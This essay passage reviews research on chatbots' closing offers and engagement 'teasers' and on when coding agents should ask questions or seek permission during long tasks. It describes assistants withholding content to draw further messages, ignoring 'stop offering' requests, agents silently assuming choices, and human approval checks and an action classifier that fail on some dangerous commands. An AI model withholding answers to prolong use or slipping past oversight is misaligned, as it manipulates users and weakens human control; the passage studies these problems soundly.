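General assistants and companions also overlap to some extent. Huang and colleagues point to people who began using a chatbot for practical tasks and later turned to it for emotional support. They cite a lawsuit alleging that a teenager who first used ChatGPT for homework came to confide in it before his suicide. The allegations concern far more than how replies ended, but a tactic that seems trivial in a reply about a recipe could matter more in a conversation like that.

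### Which invitations writers answered

None of these tests measures whether users wanted the invitations they received. *COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. They built a writing assistant that leads users through setting a goal, brainstorming, outlining, drafting and several rounds of review. Its instructions specify how to involve the user at each step, for example by asking which ideas appeal or requesting approval of a paragraph. If the user asks for something outside this sequence, the assistant must end its reply by suggesting a related follow-up or a return to the planned work.

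Fourteen graduate students each wrote one blog post with CoWriter and another with an ordinary combination of chat, document editor and uploaded sources. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.8 then marked every question, set of options, request for action and proposed next step in the assistants' messages, and noted whether the user's next message responded to each one.

| | Ordinary assistant | CoWriter |
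|---|---|---|
| Invitations per 100 words | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Share that users responded to | 47% | 57% |
| Invitations that users responded to, all sessions | 109 | 235 |
| Assistant messages per session | 16 | 25 |
| Average session | 68 minutes | 62 minutes |

Based on the totals, the ordinary assistant made about 17 invitations per session and CoWriter made about 29, slightly more than one per message for each. The ordinary assistant did this even though the researchers had removed all instructions to engage the user. Users responded to a larger share of CoWriter's invitations but still left more of them unanswered, about 13 per session compared with 9 for the ordinary assistant.

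Even so, 11 of the 14 participants found CoWriter more engaging, and 2 found the ordinary assistant more engaging. Nine found CoWriter less mentally demanding, and three found the ordinary assistant less demanding. So frequent invitations don't necessarily tire people, at least when they help a writer decide something about a long document. The study can't show how much the invitations contributed, because CoWriter also had a progress log, a separate reviewer and more precise citations.

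The response rates are approximate because the marking model agreed only moderately with people, with a kappa of 0.46 for the number of invitations in a message and 0.55 for the number that got a response. Refusals such as "no, leave it" also count as responses, so a response does not necessarily mean that the user accepted. The main figures combine offers of further work with questions about the draft, and people may ignore the two at different rates.

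An offer can be useful even if the user doesn't take it up. One participant recalled that CoWriter had listed the remaining tasks near the end, and called this very important help despite not having acted on it. Another said the recommendations for next steps got in the way. A third had the opposite problem with the ordinary assistant, which wrote the whole post without first asking how to proceed, so the participant made it start again.

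### Where the habit comes from

Four explanations could account for closing offers and teasers, and more than one may be true of the same assistant.

Preference labels could slightly favour offers, and training could amplify that into a habit, though this remains conjecture. The same could happen with teasers. A rater who reads a trip plan that ends with "One booking mistake costs most families a whole day" may not know what the mistake is, and so can't judge how much the answer has left out. The label would then reflect the rater's interest in the missing advice without penalising the answer for withholding it. The rater would probably prefer the same plan with the advice included, but could show that preference only if the comparison contained both versions.

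A model could also learn to end with a question from the sample replies in written rules. This would explain polite offers better than teasers, because none of the approved replies described earlier holds back anything valuable.

System prompts can change how often a model asks. Amar and colleagues compared two versions of the same underlying model, and the one with instructions to engage the user made more than twice as many invitations per 100 words as the one without them. But Huang and colleagues found many hooks even when they sent user messages to models with no system prompt, so those models must have acquired the behaviour in training. ChatGPT's system prompt could strengthen or suppress such a tendency.

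The remaining explanation is that developers tune assistants to keep people talking. Longer conversations can help a company sell subscriptions, and they give it more places to show any advertisements it carries. Huang and colleagues compare hooks to "dark patterns" on social media, which keep people using a product without making it more useful to them. Critics who suspect this motive can point out that a complete answer would have given the user everything in the teaser sooner.

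OpenAI rejected this aim in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). It wrote that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also said it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. The following month, it updated the *Model Spec* to include its commitment not to optimise for unhelpful time on the site.

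Return visits are a better measure of usefulness than minutes spent, because a person who feels cheated can stay away. But people also return out of habit or because a conversation left something unresolved. Several of the hooks that Huang and colleagues test for are meant to bring the user back, and a successful hook would increase return visits too.

A company whose user trials measure patterns of use, as OpenAI's do, can also end up with an engaging model without intending to. If a version with more teasers draws more messages and the developer reads them as approval, that version may win the trial even if everyone involved wants users to finish sooner. OpenAI's statement about its aims and the critics' description of the result could then both be right. This is also conjecture, since no public evidence shows that it happened with the March 2026 teasers.

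Ordinary offers can be explained without a motive to keep users engaged, since a person drafting a document often wants another step. In a university writing study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about one invitation per message with no instruction to engage anyone. An engagement motive explains teasers better, because holding back content makes sense mainly as a way to get another message. Teasers are still weak evidence of intent, since a model could have learned the style from headlines and advertisements in its pretraining data.

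Whatever the cause, developers can reduce such behaviour. The overall violation rate of xAI's models in Huang and colleagues' test fell from 67.3% for Grok-3 to 13.8% for Grok-4.7 in 19 months. The opening messages were public by the time xAI released Grok-4.7, so the model may have trained on them. But it also had the lowest rate on the longer conversations, which the researchers had kept private.

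### What the habit costs, and what offers are good for

Some drawbacks follow directly from the assistant's behavior. A teaser makes the user send an extra message and wait for content that the assistant held back. If the assistant makes another offer after the user has written "stop offering me things", it breaks an instruction, whatever the reason for the offer. In Amar and colleagues' study, users didn't respond to about half of the ordinary assistant's invitations, and those invitations at least added text for them to read.

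Repeated hooks might also make people dependent on an assistant, or lead them to skip the end of every reply and so miss a question that matters. The evidence does not establish either cost for general assistants. Huang and colleagues say their test measures behaviour linked to risk. They don't claim that a single violation harms a user, and they say that measuring harm would require observing people over time.

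The best argument for closing offers is that new users don't know what an assistant can do, and a mostly empty chat window doesn't show them. Someone who has just received a trip plan may not realise that the assistant can also turn it into a calendar, translate it for a grandparent or work out the cost. An offer tells the user about one of these options when it is useful, and the user can accept with a single word.

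That benefit shrinks as the user gains experience. Suppose an offer takes two seconds to read and saves 30 seconds of thinking and typing when the user accepts it. Offers then save time overall if the user accepts more than one in 15. A newcomer who accepts one in five gains an average of four seconds per offer, while an experienced user who accepts one in 50 loses 1.4 seconds. These numbers are hypothetical, but an assistant should probably make fewer offers to people who keep ignoring them, and a single rate for everyone will probably suit few people.

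A newcomer can learn what the assistant can do from an offer such as "I can also turn this into a calendar", even without replying. Teasers such as "There's one thing most families forget" don't have this benefit. They withhold the information until the user replies, so a family that doesn't reply may leave for a trip without their passports.

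## Asking during long tasks

In a chat, a question delays the answer by as long as the user takes to type a reply. An agent can work alone for minutes or hours, and its user may be away. If it stops to ask, it can't continue until the user comes back. If it guesses wrong, it may build many later steps on the mistake or do something irreversible.

During long tasks, agents send users clarifying questions, requests for permission and progress reports. A request for permission is a check-back, because the agent has already chosen an action and is asking for approval to carry it out. A progress report tells the user what the agent has done and will do next. It needs no answer, so it isn't a feedback invitation and the agent can keep working. If the report ends with "Shall I continue?", it becomes a check-back and can halt the work.

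### One coding task, three questions

In a hypothetical example, the owner of an online shop tells a coding agent at 6 p.m., "Let customers close their accounts, and clear out the ones that are already closed." The owner then goes home and returns at 9 a.m. The job takes about three hours.

| Possible question | If the agent guesses wrong | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Should the new variable be `closed_at` or `closure_date`? | Somebody renames it in a minute | Guess, following the names already in the code |
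| Should a closed account stay in the customer table with a mark, or move to a separate archive table? | Login, order history and sales reports all need rework | State an assumption and proceed, or ask if the owner is still there |
| May I delete the 4,000 accounts that are already closed? | The records may be gone for good | Stop before that step |

Suppose the agent asks about the database at 6:05 p.m., just after the owner has left, gets an answer at 9 a.m., and finishes at noon. If it instead marks closed accounts in the existing table and says so at the top of its report, the work is ready at 9 if that guess is right. If the guess is wrong and the owner notices immediately, two hours of rework finish the job at 11, an hour earlier than if the agent had asked. The advantage disappears if the rework takes more than three hours, if the owner overlooks the assumption, or if the owner was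 still at the desk at 6:05 and could have answered in a minute.

The deletion is different because it can't be undone unless the shop has a working backup. "Clear out" might also mean hiding the accounts from the staff's screens, so the agent needs to know what the owner meant as well as whether it may go ahead. Instead of stopping work at 6:05, the agent can finish everything else, list the accounts it would delete and leave the deletion for the morning.

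### How mistakes spread

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured what happens when an agent builds on its own unnoticed mistakes. They made 280 chains of 20 coding requests each from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The agent received each request in a fresh conversation and worked on whatever code the earlier requests had left. Hidden tests checked every result, but the agent never saw the test results. On average, ten agents completed 95% of individual requests, but only 51% of the chains ended with every test passing.

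Much of that drop is due to compounding, since 20 independent requests that each had a 95% chance of success would all succeed only 36% of the time. Requests failed about twice as often on broken code as on sound code, which is better evidence that mistakes spread. They also failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same requests did on the developers' own code, so the difficulty of the requests can't explain the whole difference. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 95.8% of the time when no earlier request had failed and 61.1% of the time when three or more had.

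The mistakes in these chains were bugs rather than misread requests, but later work would build on a wrong database design in the same way. The models were also poor at noticing such mistakes. When Cuadron and Gupta had them judge whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time. Telling the models after each failed request only that verification had failed, and giving them one attempt at repair, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

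This supports checking with the user at natural breaks in a long task, as long as the question is about something the user can judge, such as whether a customer with a closed account can still log in.

### How long an answer stays useful

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how the value of an answer changes as the work proceeds. They gave agents 84 tasks with incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. It arrived as a message from the user, such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON." The agents could not ask for it themselves, so the experiment measured the effect of timing separately from their skill at asking.

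The table shows results from only one of the three sets of tasks, the one in which agents use online tools. Each score is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know what to produce, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data to use.

| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 |
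| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so "after 10%" means at the first or second action. Learning the goal at that point was almost as good as knowing it from the start, while learning it at 30% gave only about a quarter of the benefit. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway. In this table, though, receiving it at 30% was only 0.03 better than never receiving it, and some of the averages come from very few tasks.

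They also warn that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their results on code repair don't fit this. When the missing information was a rule the code had to follow, the score was 0.81 if the rule was supplied after 10% of the work, 0.68 if it was supplied after 90%, and 0.56 if it was never supplied. A programmer can often add a rule to finished code. Similarly, if the shop owner mentions at midnight that invoices must stay on file for seven years, the agent can probably still protect them.

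In a separate test of 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every task in the test lacked some information, so the 52% doesn't show that GPT-5.2 asked needlessly, although the researchers call it an over-clarifier. Asking so late is the clearer fault, because by then an answer about the goal would have lost most of its value.

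### Agents that can ask and agents that cannot

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the two directly. It used 500 reports of real software bugs, which GPT-4o shortened until they no longer contained enough detail to fix the bugs. Each agent worked from the full report, from the short one alone, or from the short one with a simulated user who had the full report and also knew which files needed changing. In the last case, the instructions required the agent to ask the user questions.

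Asking questions raised every model's success rate, by up to 74% relative to working from the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own. The models were required to ask, and the short reports were always missing information, so these results show how much asking can help but not whether an agent knows when to ask.

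Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested that separately by giving agents either a full or a short report and making questions optional. In the neutral instruction, they told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and in the strong one, that its success depended on having all the details. The table gives the share of reports on which each model asked a question.

| Model | Neutral: full reports | Neutral: short reports | Strong: full reports | Strong: short reports |
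|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 56% | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 3% | 6% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 69% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 43% | 93% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama asked questions under both instructions whether or not it needed to. The stronger wording doubled the number of questions it asked but didn't make it any better at judging when to ask. The same wording led Claude Sonnet 4 to ask more often when it should and less often when it shouldn't. These models are now old, so their individual rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the results show that the same instruction can improve one model's judgement and only make another ask more questions.

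The better agents, the two Claude Sonnet models, also explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.03 questions per task, compared with 6.02 for Qwen 3 Coder, which asked immediately and got about the same amount of information. Exploring first delays questions about the goal, which were found to need answers almost at once, but an agent can still ask them before it changes anything.

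A later experiment suggests that a few questions are enough. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (*Asking What Matters*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write questions for a separate coding agent. The reward favoured questions that the user could answer, didn't repeat what was already in the user's report, and asked for the details most closely associated with success, such as error messages. A simulated user answered all the questions before the agent began, so this approach would suit someone who wants to leave the agent working overnight.

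| Who wrote the questions | Faults fixed, of 250 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model led GPT-5 by only three faults out of 250, so its main advantage was needing two fewer questions per task. Only about 37% of each model's questions were about information that the full report contained and the short one lacked. Many of the others, such as "What is the middleware execution order?", were ones that a person reporting a fault usually can't answer. The shop owner can say whether closed accounts should still appear in last year's sales figures, but would probably have no opinion about the archive table.

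### How often agents stop in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasts about 45 seconds. Only a small share of turns are long enough for a user to walk away, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. We'd expect this from an agent that asks when it is unsure. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures.

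The table gives the most common reasons Claude Code stopped, from a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Claude sorted the turns. The last column relates each reason to the kinds of question above.

| Reason for stopping | Share | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Clarifying question or preference elicitation |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Clarifying question about a missing fact |
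| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Clarifying question |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | Request for something only the user can supply |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Request for permission |

Cases in the largest group resemble the choice between two database designs. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and Claude might have prevented some of these by asking earlier. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

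People supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range, interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The product's defaults explain part of the change, since new users have to approve every action unless they change the setting. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the beginning.

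Other models have different habits. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, three times each, with a simulated user. A language model then classified their behavior on 23 measures. One of these, ask-user timing, records whether the agent asks questions only before its first answer, only after it, both before and after, or never. For example, when a parent wanted to limit a child's tablet use automatically, Claude asked about the device, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking.

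When information was missing, most GPT and Claude models, except some smaller versions, stated their assumptions. Qwen and Google's models more often filled the gap without asking or telling the user. In unattended work, silent assumptions are a bigger problem than too few questions. A user who reads only "Done" may not discover for weeks that the model kept closed accounts in the customer table, a choice they could have objected to at once if the model had stated it. The tasks did not include coding projects, where models may behave differently.

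These habits were also hard to change. Song and colleagues told two Gemma 4 models to handle missing information in the way they used least often. The larger model's use of that approach rose only from 1.6% to 11.6%, and the smaller model's stayed at 1.6%. Training the smaller model on records of Claude Opus 5 at work, by fine-tuning or DPO, left its overall profile about as far from Claude's as before. That comparison combines 23 habits, so it could miss a change in one of them, but the result suggests that training a model to copy a well-behaved one may not be enough to make it ask at the right times.

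### Approving without reading

Claude Code used to ask for approval of every file change and command by default, which, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes, meant a user couldn't start a large task and walk away. Frequent requests may also lead users to approve them without reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

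That figure alone is weak evidence, because someone who read every request carefully would also approve 97% of them if 97% of the commands were harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

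Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that approving becomes a habit, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so a habit formed during the session can't be the main reason for the approvals. The testers may already have had the habit, failed to recognise the danger or cared little about a test environment that held none of their own work.

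By the earlier arithmetic, asking a user who catches 13.6% of mistakes is worth about 14% as much as asking a perfectly attentive one. An agent that asks before each of 200 harmless commands may therefore get less protection when it asks its one important question, whether to delete the customers' records.

Anthropic used the study to support its auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is large. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier misses 11%.

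Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Plans may be wrong more often than single actions, but the 39% rate shows that users don't approve everything. Users can also judge a plan that says "erase closed accounts permanently" more easily than the database command that would do it.

### Fewer stops, better placed

An agent and its user can settle many permissions before the work begins. In its September 2025 rules for agents, OpenAI compares the agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The agent may act only where the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to the actions, intermediate goals and costs. It should also prefer reversible actions and disclose any irreversible ones.

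For the shop, the scope might be "Change any code you need to, test on a copy of the database, spend no more than $20, and don't touch real customer records." The agent can then choose the variable name and the database design without stopping, but it clearly needs a new agreement before the deletion. No scope can cover every situation, though. If the agent discovers at 8 p.m. that the shop's payment provider also stores customer records, the scope may not make clear whether it can close those accounts, and it should leave that step for the morning.

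An upfront plan can expose misunderstandings that a list of permissions would miss. GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, gives a plan that the user can correct while the model works. An owner who is still at the desk can change the database design at 6:05, and if the owner has left, the model continues without waiting for a reply. OpenAI gives no figures for how often users correct a plan or how much work this saves. A plan also helps only if it includes the mistaken assumption.

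Auto mode removes most of the remaining requests for permission. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approvals. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. With fewer requests, users might read the important ones more carefully, but this is conjecture. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review actions that make high-stakes changes to systems customers depend on.

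Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. If the shop's agent has only a copy of the database and mistakenly deletes records overnight, the owner can make another copy in a few minutes. But someone still has to decide in the morning what to do with the 4,000 real records.
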